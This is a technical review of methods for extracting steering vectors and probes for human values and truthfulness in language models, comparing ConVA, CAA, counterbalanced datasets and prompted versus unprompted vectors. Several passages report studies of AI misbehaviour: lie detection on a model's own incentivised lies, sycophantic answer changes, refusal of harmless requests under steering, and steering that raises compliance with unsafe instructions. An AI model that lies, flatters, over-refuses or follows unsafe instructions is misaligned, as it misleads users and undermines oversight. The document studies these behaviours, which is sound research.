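For the main test, GPT-4o wrote 100 questions per value, each asking for a choice between an action that fits the value and one that doesn't. GPT-4o then judged whether the steered model's answer prioritized the value. On Llama-2-7b-chat, Jin and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 29.6% across the ten values, though they don't state the baseline, and at least 97% of answers were fluent. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct and several Qwen2.5 models, they report average gains of 13.8% to 41.2% over the strongest baseline. ConVA also worked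 when the prompt told the model to play someone who violates the value.

Three people rated a sample of 100 questions, with the answers from three methods on Llama-2-7b-chat. The table gives the range across the three raters.

| Method | Answers that favour the value | Fluent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting the model to hold the value | 30–43% | 99–100% |
| Contrastive activation addition (CAA) | 47–52% | 85–86% |
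| ConVA | 79–87% | 99–100% |

### How much the matching contributed

ConVA steered better than CAA in the human ratings, but matched pairs may not be the reason. ConVA also gets its direction from a probe instead of a difference in means, steers at many layers, and adjusts the strength at every token. Any of these could account for the gap. Jin and colleagues found that steering at several layers consistently beat steering at one.

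Only the ConVA ablation isolates the effect of the dataset. It used texts from the straightforward prompts and changed nothing else in the method, and control of the values was consistently worse. The paper plots the results without giving an average, so the size of the benefit is hard to state, but they support the claim that the controlled texts give a more useful vector.

The two datasets differ in more than matching, though. The controlled prompts also ask for variety, explain what the value means, and request stories about conduct instead of statements of agreement. More varied texts could improve the vector even without matched negatives. Changing the data also affects which layers pass the accuracy test and how strongly ConVA steers the model. A better test of matching would keep the 100 controlled positives and have GPT-4o write 100 negatives from equally detailed templates, without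 seeing the positives. Comparing the resulting vector with ConVA's would show the effect of the rewriting.

Another problem is that GPT-4o wrote the training texts, wrote the test questions and scored the answers. Its scoring seems sound here, because it agreed with the majority of the human raters on 94% of answers, but model judges are not always so reliable. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) had several models rate how strongly texts expressed Schwartz's values on a scale from −10 to 10. The sign-flip rate was 48%, so whether a text counted as for or against a value often depended on which model rated it. Rewording the prompt moved a rating by 3.6 points on average.

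Agreement on the scores doesn't help if the training texts and the test questions share a bias. If GPT-4o tends to associate security with money, for example, both may overemphasize money, and a vector with a financial component would do well on the test. GPT-4o also wrote the training texts, whereas Han and colleagues avoid this mismatch by using responses from the model under study.

The wording of the questions may matter more. Jin and colleagues print ten of their questions for achievement, such as whether Jacob should focus on becoming the top salesperson instead of mentoring new employees. In all ten, answering "yes" favours achievement. A vector that only made the model more encouraging would therefore score well on achievement, and on every other value if the other sets follow the same pattern. Reversing half of the questions, so that "no" favours the value, would test for this.

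### Opposition or absence as the negative

A negative text can oppose the value or merely lack it, and the two choices give different vectors. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, defines negative samples as either opposite to the concept or independent of it.

Suppose that a text which raises the question of security at all shifts the activation by *m*, whichever side it takes. Supporting security adds *s*, and opposing it subtracts *s*. Opposition also tends to bring other features with it, and *r* stands for their combined shift. If the context is otherwise the same, the two contrasts are

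$$\text{supporting} - \text{opposing} = (m + s) - (m - s + r) = 2s - r$$

$$\text{supporting} - \text{neutral} = (m + s) - 0 = m + s$$

Opposing negatives cancel *m*, because both texts are about security, but they add *r* to the vector. Neutral negatives avoid adding *r* but don't cancel *m*, so the vector partly measures whether a text discusses security. If *m* and *s* are at right angles and *m* is longer than *s*, a text that argues against security has a positive projection on *m* + *s* and so appears to support security.

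ConVA uses opposition, and its straightforward prompts did too, so the ablation says nothing about this choice. Several things could make up *r*:

- **Negation.** The easiest way to reverse an action is to add "not" or "refused to". *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) used pairs of sentences with and without a negating word, in four languages, to isolate a direction for negation by the difference in means. The same subtraction would put negation into a value vector if the negative texts contained more of it.
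- **Stance.** The positive prompts ask for promotion of the value and the negative prompt asks for resistance. All ten of ConVA's datasets have this contrast, so a general direction for embracing or resisting something could enter all ten vectors.
- **Mood.** The positive template suggests a satisfying conclusion. The rewriting prompt asks for a justification, but not for an equally happy ending.
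- **A rival value.** People usually have a reason for acting against a value, and the reason is often another value. "Freely" was among the words frequent only in the negative security texts, which suggests that the vector is partly security minus self-direction.
- **The order of writing.** Every negative text is a rewrite and no positive text is. If GPT-4o's rewrites are longer or stiffer than its first versions, the vector will include that too.

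Researchers can reduce most of these differences when they write the data. They can have the model write half of the pairs starting from the negative text, describe opposing conduct without negating words (for example, "left the door open"), and compare length and mood between the sets. The rival value is harder to remove, because a character with no reason to act against security would seem careless, and the request for a justification was meant to prevent that.

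Other studies contrast the presence of a value with its absence. Abootorabi and colleagues' dataset of about 26,000 items pairs each value-aligned answer with a value-neutral answer to the same question. Because both answers address the same question, much of the topic stays fixed, but only one answer has to bring up the value. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* uses the same kind of contrast.

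Opposing negatives are safer for measuring whether a reply favours or rejects security, provided the researcher balances negation and mood. Neutral negatives are the natural choice for finding replies in which security plays any part, because *m* is useful for that. A researcher who collects supporting, opposing and neutral texts can also estimate the unwanted part, *m* + *r*/2, by taking the average of the supporting and opposing activations and subtracting the neutral average. A vector meant to represent support for security should not lie mostly along this estimate.

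### Reuse of the pairs and the procedure

Yang and colleagues ran the most direct later test. They used ConVA's pairs and test questions but removed the gate, so that steering applied to every prompt, and compared ConVA with CAA and with their own method, which adjusts selected neurons. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ConVA's gains varied by value and were small or negligible for some, including power and conformity. CAA's gains were more consistent, the reverse of what Jin and colleagues found. For achievement, ConVA raised the success rate from 6% to 28%, and the neuron method raised it to 52%.

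Differences in set-up may explain some of the gap between the two studies. Yang and colleagues trained their probes on 70 of the 100 pairs per value, a smaller share than the 80% at which Jin and colleagues had already seen losses for achievement and power. Yang and colleagues also told their judge, GPT-4.1-mini, to fail any answer that weighed pros and cons. Still, the same pairs did not reliably produce strong vectors when another group used them.

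The damage to general ability did not recur either. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 64.1% on MMLU when steered by ConVA without the gate, against 65.7% unsteered, and two other models showed almost no change. Ungated steering with these pairs therefore doesn't always cause the collapse that Jin and colleagues saw on Llama-2-7b-chat.

Yang and colleagues also measured how much steering towards one value raised the others. They divided each unintended increase by that value's gain when it was the target. The average ratio was 0.673 for ConVA and 0.402 for the neuron method. Some spillover between neighbours on Schwartz's circle is legitimate, but ConVA's spillover spread widely across the four broader groups. A component of stance or encouragement in all ten vectors would have this effect, though the experiment doesn't identify the cause. Matching removes differences between a value's positive and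 negative texts, but it can't remove a difference that the instructions create for every value.

*VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) extended the procedure to 31 values, including cultural dimensions, moral theories, and ideas such as honour and karma. Its prompt asks for two responses to the same scenario, one that strongly expresses the value and one that "deliberately avoids or opposes it". This mixes the two kinds of negative in one dataset. For truthfulness, avoiding the value might produce a vague answer, while opposing it might produce a lie. The resulting vector would average the two contrasts in unknown proportions.

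Zheng and colleagues applied principal components, the difference in means and ConVA's probe to the same pairs, so their study is useful for comparing ways of extracting a direction. They steered a model towards several relevant values in turn and had a second model combine the answers. When the steered model was Llama-3-8B, principal components gave the highest coverage of relevant values in health scenarios with six of the seven combining models. The probe gave the closest match to the spread of human answers to opinion polls, also with six of the seven. Each method had its own rule for steering strength, so these rankings don't isolate the quality of the directions.

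As a control, Zheng and colleagues replaced the value vectors with random ones. Coverage was 31–38% with the value vectors and 12–26% with random ones, so the pairs yield directions with relevant content. But a vector for a value's typical topics would probably also give higher coverage than a random one, so this control doesn't show whether the rewriting separated the value from its context.

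## Varying the context so that its effects cancel

Rewriting a text keeps most of its context fixed, but some features, such as negation and the character's motive, tend to change along with the value. To counterbalance these features, the researcher lets them vary but arranges the texts so that each feature appears equally often in the positive and negative texts, or more often in the positive texts in half of the data and more often in the negative texts in the other half.

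### Value by context

Suppose half the texts on each side are about digital matters and half are about neighbours. As before, *g* is the value's shift and *b* is the shift of a digital topic. To allow for an interaction, the statisticians' term for a value's shift that depends on the topic, let the value shift activations by *g* + *c* in digital texts and by *g* − *c* in texts about neighbours. Leaving out what all the texts share, the four groups have these averages:

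| | Digital topic | Neighbours | Both topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expresses security | *g* + *c* + *b* | *g* − *c* | *g* + *b*/2 |
| Opposes security | *b* | 0 | *b*/2 |
| Difference | *g* + *c* | *g* − *c* | *g* |

The bottom-right cell is the difference-in-means vector, and it contains neither *b* nor *c*. Matched pairs that were all about digital matters would also remove *b*, but they would give *g* + *c*. How well that vector works on texts about neighbours depends on its dot product with the value's shift there:

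$$(g + c)\cdot(g - c) = \lVert g\rVert^2 - \lVert c\rVert^2$$

If *c* is longer than *g*, the result is negative, and the vector ranks texts about neighbours backwards.

Counterbalancing also works on a feature that changes whenever the value does. In half the pairs, the positive text could be "Maria locked the door" and the negative text "Maria did not lock the door". In the other half, the positive text could be "Maria did not leave the door open" and the negative text "Maria left the door open". The word "not" predicts the label perfectly within each half but doesn't predict it across the whole dataset, so its shift cancels.

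### Truth and negation

The best-documented example comes from work on truth. Researchers trained classifiers to tell true statements from false ones, but others found that these classifiers failed on statements containing "not". In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark investigated this failure by running simple statements of the form "The city of Paris is in France" through Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

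In the statements about which country a city is in, the false countries were drawn with the same frequencies as the true ones, so that statements ending in "China" were not mostly true or mostly false. This could not remove the association between a city and its own country, which appear together only in the true statements. A direction for closely associated words would therefore separate true from false statements just as effectively as a direction for truth. Negation reverses the link between association and truth, because "The city of Paris is not in France" is false but contains associated words. The log probability that the largest model gave a statement correlated with its truth at 0.85 for plain statements about cities and at −0.63 for negated ones.

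Training on statements together with their opposites improved accuracy on other datasets. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) later compared the published probes with a classifier that saw only the wording. When trained on "x is larger than y" and tested on "x is smaller than y", the wording classifier got every answer wrong, while the probes scored only 7% on the 13-billion-parameter model and 55% on the 70-billion-parameter one. Training on both kinds of comparison removed the shortcut of relying on wording but kept the information about truth. On Spanish translations, the wording classifier was then at chance (49%) and both probes reached 97%.

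The results for steering were less consistent. Marks and Tegmark added each difference-in-means vector to the activations for false statements about Spanish words, and subtracted it for true ones. In the table, 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labelled false statements true as confidently as it did true statements, or the reverse.

| Training statements | 13 billion: false to true, true to false | 70 billion: false to true, true to false |
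|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77, 0.90 | 0.58, 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.85, 0.97 | 0.81, 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | 0.71, 0.79 | 0.67, 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.26, 0.53 | 0.66, 1.03 |

Adding the opposite statements helped for cities but greatly weakened the number vector in the smaller model, which surprised Marks and Tegmark. The vector's length may explain the weakening. In that model, the "larger" and "smaller" statements separated in nearly opposite directions, so averaging them cancels most of the shift and leaves a short vector. Accuracy depends only on a vector's direction, but the steering test used each vector at its full length. Comparing steering before and after counterbalancing therefore requires vectors of equal length.

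### Separating the general part from the part that flips

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, estimated both parts of the truth signal. They used six topics, with plain and negated statements for each, and modelled the activation of a statement in dataset *i* as

$$a \approx \mu_i + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

Here μᵢ is the dataset's average activation, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and *p* is 1 for plain statements and −1 for negated ones. Subtracting the activation for false statements from that for true ones gives 2(*t_G* + *t_P*) for plain statements and 2(*t_G* − *t_P*) for negated ones. The general truth direction *t_G* therefore corresponds to *g* in the two-by-two table, and *t_P*, whose contribution changes sign under negation, corresponds to *c*.

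Bürger and colleagues fitted the two directions by least squares at layer 12 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using equal numbers of statements from each training topic. They then tested the directions on a topic they had left out. The general direction classified both plain and negated statements well. The other direction was accurate on plain statements but wrong on nearly every negated one.

They then built a lie detector from the general direction and a second direction for whether a statement is negated. The detector was right about 95% of the time on the model's own replies in role-play scenarios, some with an incentive to lie, compared with 79% for ordinary logistic regression. The balanced training data alone doesn't account for this gap, because both methods used the same data and did equally well on new topics (about 94%). The role-play test was small, with 49 clear lies and 55 clear truthful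 replies.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, repeated the analysis at every layer of a similar model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, *t_P* explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and *t_G* about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about 33%, and in later layers *t_G* dominated. Given the dot product above, a probe trained only on plain statements should rank negated statements backwards where *t_P* is longer, fail to separate true ones from false ones where the two vectors are equally long, and rank them correctly where *t_G* is longer. Probes from layers 4 to 10 did rank negated statements almost perfectly backwards, and the problem disappeared in the middle layers.

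If values behave the same way, a value direction from an early layer needs counterbalancing more than one from a later layer. Testing on the kind of text used for training would not show this need, because the probes trained on plain statements were already nearly perfect on plain statements at layer 4.

### How far the directions generalize

Context can vary by dataset as well as by negation. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a difference-in-means probe on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. It was 77% accurate on new questions from that set but averaged only 51% across eight other datasets, where guessing would give 50%. Probes trained on about 40 datasets reached about 70% on kinds of task they weren't trained on. The variety of datasets mattered much more than their size, and about 10 examples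 from each were enough. However, these broader probes combined activations from several places in the model, so the result doesn't show that there is a single truthfulness direction in the residual stream.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found both general and domain-specific directions in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They tested five types of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. They also tested two harder cases. In one, the model changed its earlier answer to agree with the user. In the other, the prompt asked the model to play a dishonest person, so a true statement went against what the user expected.

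Probes trained on any of the five types worked well on the other four but did little better than chance on the harder cases. A probe trained on all the domains together worked on all of them. The failures therefore came from narrow training data, and a general direction exists. But because the joint probe was trained on examples from every domain, its success doesn't mean that it would detect a new kind of lie.

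The general direction was worse for steering. On factual questions, steering with domain-specific directions widened the gap in log probability between correct and incorrect answers by 0.05 on average in an 8-billion-parameter model, while the general direction narrowed it by 0.07. Both effects are small. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy, which is irrelevant to factual questions. A direction for a value such as security, averaged over many contexts, may likewise be better for measuring that value across all kinds of text than for steering replies about one subject.

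Probes can also transfer poorly to harder tasks. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested transfer from plain to negated statements in Llama models of up to 70 billion parameters. Poulis and colleagues cite it as finding strong transfer across simple logical changes but weaker transfer to question-answering datasets. Their own experiments suggest that the number of reasoning steps affects transfer. They trained a probe on statements about how many of two cities are in a given country, then tested it on statements about five cities. It ranked a true statement above a false one 57% of the time, compared with 82% for a probe trained on the five-city statements.

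*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) extracted separate directions for "true" and "false" in 16 models and found that they were not exact opposites, so truth and falsehood may not lie on one line. Support for a value and opposition to it could differ in the same way, and subtracting the average activation for one from the average for the other would hide this.

### Searching without labels

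Counterbalancing works because the labels tell the researcher which texts to average together. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed what happens to methods that don't use labels. Such methods take a question, add each of two possible answers to make a pair, and look for structure in the activations of many pairs. The best known, contrast-consistent search (CCS), trains a probe *p* to minimize

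$$\bigl[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\bigr]^2 + \min\{p(x^+), p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term requires the probabilities of the two answers to add up to one, and the second requires the probe to be confident. Truth satisfies both conditions, but so does any yes-or-no feature *h* of the question. Setting *p*(*x*⁺) = *h* and *p*(*x*⁻) = 1 − *h* makes both terms zero, even if *h* only records whether the question mentions a cat.

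Farquhar and colleagues tested this on film reviews with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. Each pair contained the same review twice, followed once by "positive" and once by "negative" as its sentiment. They added "Banana" to the end of both texts in a random half of the pairs and "Shed" in the rest. Accuracy on sentiment fell to 50% for all the unsupervised methods. Principal component analysis and a clustering method mostly sorted the reviews by the added word instead, and so did many runs of CCS.

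Since both texts in a pair ended in the same word, any fixed shift that "Banana" caused would have cancelled in the subtraction. The word must also have changed the difference between "positive" and "negative", which is an interaction like *c* in the two-by-two table. Random assignment makes *c* cancel in a labelled average, but an unsupervised method picks out the most prominent pattern, which here was *c*. Logistic regression with labels worked well in all the experiments.

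Inserting a character's opinion, "Alice thinks it is positive", likewise made the methods predict Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probe may only have detected whether the two sentiment words in the text matched. Either way, a search for values without labels could just as easily return the user's opinion.

### Building contrasts automatically

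Wang and colleagues' AutoLexSteer automates the choice of contrast for single words. To steer from "treasury" to "bank", it prompts the model to guess a word from each of two lists of clues. Both lists contain clues that fit either word, such as "money" and "finance". The positive list adds clues such as "teller", and the negative list adds clues such as "bonds". Both prompts use the same question and require a one-word answer, so their syntax and answer format are the same.

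GPT-4o writes 500 pairs of lists for each pair of words, and four filters then remove about three-quarters of them:

1. A word check rejects lists that give the answer away, contain vague clues such as "thing", or differ in length by more than two tokens.
2. GPT-4o checks that the clues fit their words and that the two lists are balanced.
3. A probe tests whether the steered model's activations distinguish the positive from the negative lists.
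4. A final check removes near-duplicates.

Like any test of accuracy on similar texts, the probe filter lets confounds through.

The method so far uses matching. It then varies the context by averaging vectors for several starting words, such as "treasury", "lender" and "brokerage", that all steer towards "bank". The individual vectors had cosine similarities of only about 0.3 to 0.4, partly because each points away from a different word. Averaging five of them raised the steering score on Llama-3.1-8B from 1.28 to 1.46 out of 2 where the target word already fitted, and from 0.66 to 0.79 where a starting word fitted better. The average also worked to some extent on starting words not used to build it (0.59), and had little effect on unrelated text (0.23).

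Wang and colleagues also tried the method on two behaviours, with starting words they chose by hand. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 2 for how clearly they showed the behaviour.

| Method | Refusal of harmful requests | Refusal of harmless requests | Correction of false claims | Disagreement with reasonable claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| CAA | 1.36 | 0.58 | 1.24 | 0.62 |
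| AutoLexSteer | 1.66 | 0.28 | 1.54 | 0.30 |

AutoLexSteer had a larger effect than CAA where the behaviour was appropriate and about half CAA's effect where it wasn't. The two methods differ in prompt format, filtering and averaging, so the comparison doesn't show which of these differences helped. Wang and colleagues call the behavioural results preliminary.

Because the vector is an average over matched pairs, varying the rival value from pair to pair may reduce its effect. If the negative texts reject security in favor of freedom in some pairs, pleasure in others and ambition in the rest, each rival contributes only a fraction of its shift to the vector.

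### Matching, counterbalancing and the number of contexts

The choice depends on what happens to a feature when the value changes:

- **Match** features that a rewrite can keep, such as names, setting and length.
- **Counterbalance** features that have to change with the value but can change in either direction, such as negation or the character's other motives.
- **Do both** for features that might alter how the model represents the value, such as topic. Each pair stays within one topic, and the topics vary across pairs. ConVA's four templates do this for grammatical person and sentence type.

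Leaving a feature out of the prompts is sometimes simpler than varying it. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* used prompts about a "person" and averaged only over the words for age, to stop the age direction from changing gender.

Exact balance is practical for a few features. Three two-way features give eight combinations on each side, but ten give 1,024, so beyond a handful the researcher has to assign features at random and accept some imbalance. If a feature shifts activations *R* times as far as the value, at right angles to it, an imbalance of δ between the two sides gives

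$$\cos(v, g) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (\delta R)^2}}$$

To keep the cosine above 0.95, δ*R* must stay below about 0.33. If a topic shifts activations 2.5 times as far as the value does, the imbalance can be up to 13 percentage points, and random assignment with 30 texts on each side typically produces less than that. With ten such features at right angles to one another, the limit for each falls to about 4 points, and meeting it takes about 290 texts on each side. These figures don't include ordinary noise, which may require more texts.

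Interactions depend on the number of contexts instead of the number of texts. Suppose vectors extracted separately in different contexts have equal lengths and a typical cosine of γ with each other, and the parts they don't share are unrelated. The average of *k* such vectors then has this cosine with the shared part:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\gamma}{\gamma + (1-\gamma)/k}}$$

| Typical cosine between contexts (γ) | Contexts needed for a cosine of 0.95 |
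|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3 |
| 0.6 | 7 |
| 0.35 | 18 |
| 0.1 | 84 |

AutoLexSteer's vectors are near the third row, where an average of five would reach about 0.85. For the same total number of texts, 40 contexts with 10 texts each are usually better than 4 contexts with 100 each, which fits what Liu and colleagues found for truth.

A researcher can estimate γ by extracting one vector per context, though noise makes the estimate too low when each context has few texts. Ying and colleagues found that the ordinary cosine between probes predicted transfer only moderately well. A cosine that gives more weight to directions in which the test activations vary more predicted it almost perfectly.

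Comparing vectors from random subsets of pairs, as Braun did with a set of 500, measures only noise. To find out whether there are enough contexts, the researcher has to leave out whole contexts and see how much the vector changes. Even then, the formula treats any confound shared by all the contexts as part of the value.

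## Choosing between prompted and unprompted responses

The texts in ConVA and similar datasets come from a second model. A researcher can instead record activations while the model under study answers questions, which shows how it represents a value as it writes. The answers must include some that express the value and some that don't, and the researcher can get both kinds with or without prompting for them.

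One way to get responses that express a value is to instruct the model to hold it, usually in a system prompt, a message before the conversation that sets the model's behaviour. Another is to give no instruction and sort the responses by whether they express the value. The contrast between responses with and without the value then also includes the instruction in the first method, and the topics that lead the model to express the value in the second.

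### What each contrast contains

Each token's activation depends on all the text before it. A system prompt therefore affects the activations on the response, even if the researcher averages only over the response tokens.

Suppose a model answers the same questions with and without an instruction to value security. The questions cancel, which leaves

$$v = g + d + k$$

Here *g* is the shift due to the value, as before. The shift *d* comes from the instruction's presence and wording in the context, and *k* comes from obeying an instruction, whatever it asks for.

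Without instructions, *d* and *k* disappear, but the questions no longer cancel, because a model is more likely to mention safety when someone asks about medicines or passwords than when someone asks for a poem. The vector then contains those topics in proportion to their imbalance, as in the bias formula.

A third design uses the instruction for every response, then sorts the responses by whether they express the value. This cancels *d*, because both sets have the instruction. It doesn't cancel *k*, because the responses that express the value are also the ones that follow the instruction. Differences in topic also remain, since some questions leave little room for the value even with the instruction.

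### One set of queries, with and without a value prompt

Han and colleagues compared the second and third designs on the 26,334 real user queries they had selected as relevant to Schwartz's values. They ran each query once with an empty system prompt and once with a prompt that told the model to hold the target value. They drew the value prompt for each query at random from a set of 500, made by putting 100 wordings of the value's definition into each of five templates. One template assigns the model a profile, and another shows the model strongly agreeing that it prioritizes the value.

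GPT-4o-mini then labelled each response on a five-step scale from strongly opposing the value to strongly aligning with it, and these labels determined whether the response went into the "expressed" or the "unexpressed" set. The labels agreed with human annotators' labels 91.5% of the time on a sample of 300 items. For each value and condition, Han and colleagues computed one difference-in-means vector from the two sets. They call the vectors from unprompted responses "intrinsic" and those from prompted responses "prompted".

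Varying the prompts keeps any one template from dominating the vector. But it doesn't remove the effect of naming the value, because all five templates name it.

### The two sets were not matched by query

Both conditions used the same queries, so a difference between the prompted and unprompted vectors doesn't come from a different pool of questions. But Han and colleagues don't describe matching the expressed set to the unexpressed set within each condition. A query that produces only one response can contribute to only one of these sets.

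In the paper's achievement example, the expressed response answers a question about how to increase one's salary, while the unexpressed response answers someone who wants to stop measuring their worth by productivity, so the two differ in topic as well as value. The unexpressed response also argues against achievement instead of leaving it out, so the unexpressed set includes opposition to the value.

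The logit lens gives some evidence that the vectors contain information about topics. Han and colleagues applied it in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to the original vectors and to what remained of each after they projected out the other condition's vector. The unprompted remainder promotes "famous", "tourist", "romantic" and "tour" for tradition, and "Business", "Industry", "Market" and "Automation" for power. Han and colleagues take such lists as a sign that unprompted expression uses a broader vocabulary. A simpler explanation is that people who ask about old towns to visit get answers that mention heritage, and people who ask about business get answers that mention influence. However, they applied the lens only at the last layer, while the steering experiments mostly used layers near the middle of the model.

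### Steering with the two vectors

To test the vectors, Han and colleagues steered the model while it filled in Schwartz's questionnaire, which describes people and asks how similar the respondent is to each on a six-point scale. They also had the model answer the items freely, and a judge scored the answers from 0 to 10. The table shows the average gain across ten values and five languages, with a steering multiplier of 4 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 2 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

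| Vector | Qwen, questionnaire | Qwen, free answers | Llama, questionnaire | Llama, free answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprompted | +1.74 | +0.98 | +1.10 | +0.60 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 | +1.40 | +0.83 |
| Unprompted, overlap removed | +0.47 | +0.48 | +0.37 | +0.03 |
| Prompted, overlap removed | +1.62 | +0.52 | +1.05 | +0.35 |

Prompted vectors also steered more strongly on average in four other models, though the difference was only about 0.1 points in two of them. On the questionnaire, the prompted vectors kept most of their effect without the overlap, while the unprompted ones lost most of theirs. Han and colleagues conclude that prompting adds something the unprompted vector lacks.

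The free answers make it less clear that the addition is more of the value. On Qwen, the two remainders raised the scores almost equally. On Llama, the prompted remainder still raised them more, but both effects were small. As with ConVA's test questions, a general tendency to agree could raise the questionnaire scores for all ten values. Subtracting the model's average rating over all items, a common correction with human respondents, would help separate this tendency from the target value.

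Removing the overlap shortened the prompted vectors by 32–73%, so the same multiplier steered the model less strongly. Weaker steering can help, as it did on Llama with a multiplier of 4, where the prompted remainder outperformed the full prompted vector on the questionnaire in all five languages. As with the truth vectors, a fair comparison requires vectors of equal length.

### Why the remainders are hard to interpret

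It is tempting to read each remainder as the part that belongs only to prompted or only to unprompted expression, but the subtraction doesn't isolate such parts. Suppose the value, a topic and obedience lie along three directions at right angles. The unprompted vector is (3, 2, 0), with 3 units of value and 2 of topic, and the prompted vector is (3, 0, 2), with 3 units of value and 2 of obedience. Projecting each out of the other gives

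$$v_{\text{unprompted only}} = (0.92,\; 2,\; -1.38), \qquad v_{\text{prompted only}} = (0.92,\; -1.38,\; 2)$$

Both remainders still contain nearly a third of the value, so a remainder that steers the model towards the value is weak evidence of a second mechanism for it. Each remainder also contains the other vector's confound with the sign reversed. Any two vectors with a cosine of *c* have remainders with a cosine of −*c*.

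The word lists show this reversal. The unprompted remainder for tradition has "tourist" among its most promoted words, while the prompted remainder has it among its most suppressed. The unprompted remainder for conformity suppresses "conformity" and "harmony", and the one for stimulation suppresses "stimulation" and "adrenaline". The subtraction would produce this pattern if the prompted vectors contained the values' names, which the instructions supply.

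Some of the name's effect also appears in the steered models' text. When Han and colleagues steered towards achievement, common words were "work", "project" and "high" with the unprompted vector, and "achievement", "growth" and "goals" with the prompted one. Prompted steering also gave less varied wording. The same difference appeared between the model's prompted and unprompted responses without steering.

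They then rewrote the prompts to describe behaviour without naming the value, for instance by saying that the model seeks out difficult tasks. They call the recovery in diversity slight, but it closed nearly four-fifths of the gap between prompted and unprompted steering on their length-adjusted measure of varied wording. The words that the vectors promote, as seen through the logit lens, remained almost as concentrated as before. Leaving out the name is therefore worthwhile, but it doesn't make a prompted vector equivalent to an unprompted one.

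### A component common to all ten prompted vectors

If prompting adds obedience, it should add a similar component for every value. To test this, Han and colleagues subtracted each value's unprompted vector from its prompted vector. The ten differences had a mean pairwise cosine of 0.476, whereas unrelated vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions would have cosines close to zero. The average direction of the differences explained 48% to 68% of the variance across them.

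Steering along the average direction also made models more compliant with instructions unrelated to values, including unsafe ones. Steering with a tradition or benevolence vector extracted from prompted responses can therefore change how readily the model follows instructions. If an auditor uses the vector for measurement, a response could score high on tradition partly because the model was following a system prompt.

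Calling the component "instruction following" may be too broad. Han and colleagues tested it on translations in which the instruction specified a person's gender. At the strongest setting, accuracy rose from 40% to 45% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 46% to 52% on Llama. They also tested simple requirements that a program can check, such as including a keyword or keeping to a length. Accuracy on these rose from 28.5% to 30.4% on the same Qwen model but fell from 30.3% to 14.6% on Llama, and a smaller Qwen model also lost about half its accuracy. Han and colleagues suggest that the component can't add skills a model lacks. This would explain a lack of improvement but not the halved accuracy, which may come from general damage caused by strong steering.

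*Who is In Charge?* (2025) provides some separate evidence for this kind of confound. It built steering vectors to make a model favour system instructions over conflicting user instructions. In case studies, the vectors strengthened instruction following whichever role the instruction came from, although their overall effects somewhat resembled those of random changes.

Vectors for prompted roles also share a large component. *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* (Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad, 2026) extracted vectors for six occupational roles, including a lawyer, a professor and a cashier, by subtracting the model's activations under its default prompt from its activations under each role prompt, on the same 90 questions. A direction shared by all six roles accounted for 36% to 84% of each vector's squared length.

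The shared part had little effect on steering, however. On Qwen, the full vectors raised the proportion of answers that fully expressed the role by 22.8 percentage points. The role-specific remainder alone raised it by 16.9 points and the shared part alone by 4.4, though Sampedro Mazon and colleagues added the two parts at unequal sizes. A component can therefore make up most of a vector but contribute little to the behaviour a test measures. It would still affect any projection onto the vector, so it is a bigger problem for reading values than the steering result suggests.

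Sampedro Mazon and colleagues ruled out answer length and a formatting instruction as what the shared part of the vectors represents, but did not identify what it does represent. On Qwen, the role prompt replaced a default line stating the model's identity, so the vectors may partly represent the absence of that line. Repeating the extraction would not have exposed the shared part. At the usual range of settings, separate extractions of the same role had cosines of about 0.9 or more with each other, and each was closest to its own role's average.

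### The shared axes and Schwartz's circle

Combining the two conditions may give a better direction than using either alone. For each value, Han and colleagues used singular value decomposition to find a shared axis, the line that captures as much as possible of the combined squared length of the two conditions' vectors. A difference axis is perpendicular to it. When the vectors have equal length, the shared axis follows their sum and the difference axis follows their difference.

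In the three-direction example, the sum is (6, 2, 2). Its cosine with the value is 0.90, compared with 0.83 for each vector, because the topic and obedience each appear in only one vector. If the prompted vector also contained 2 units of topic, the sum would be (6, 4, 2) and its cosine would be 0.80, lower than the unprompted vector's 0.83. Han and colleagues derive both vectors from the same queries, so the shared axis probably retains topics that draw out the value in both conditions.

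The ten shared axes recovered at least the outline of Schwartz's circle, but the difference axes did not. Han and colleagues rotated and scaled the axes to fit the theoretical circle as closely as possible. For the four broader groups of values, the fit (R², where 1 is perfect) was 0.60 to 0.71 in three models, compared with 0.53 to 0.56 for random directions. For all ten values, the fit was 0.29 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, compared with 0.23 for random directions, but in the other two models the difference was less than 0.01. In all three models, the fit was clearly better than with shuffled labels.

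This is stronger evidence for the broad groups than for the order of the ten values. It also doesn't rule out topic as an explanation, since neighbouring values tend to come up in similar conversations. For example, questions about religion and family customs can draw out both tradition and conformity.

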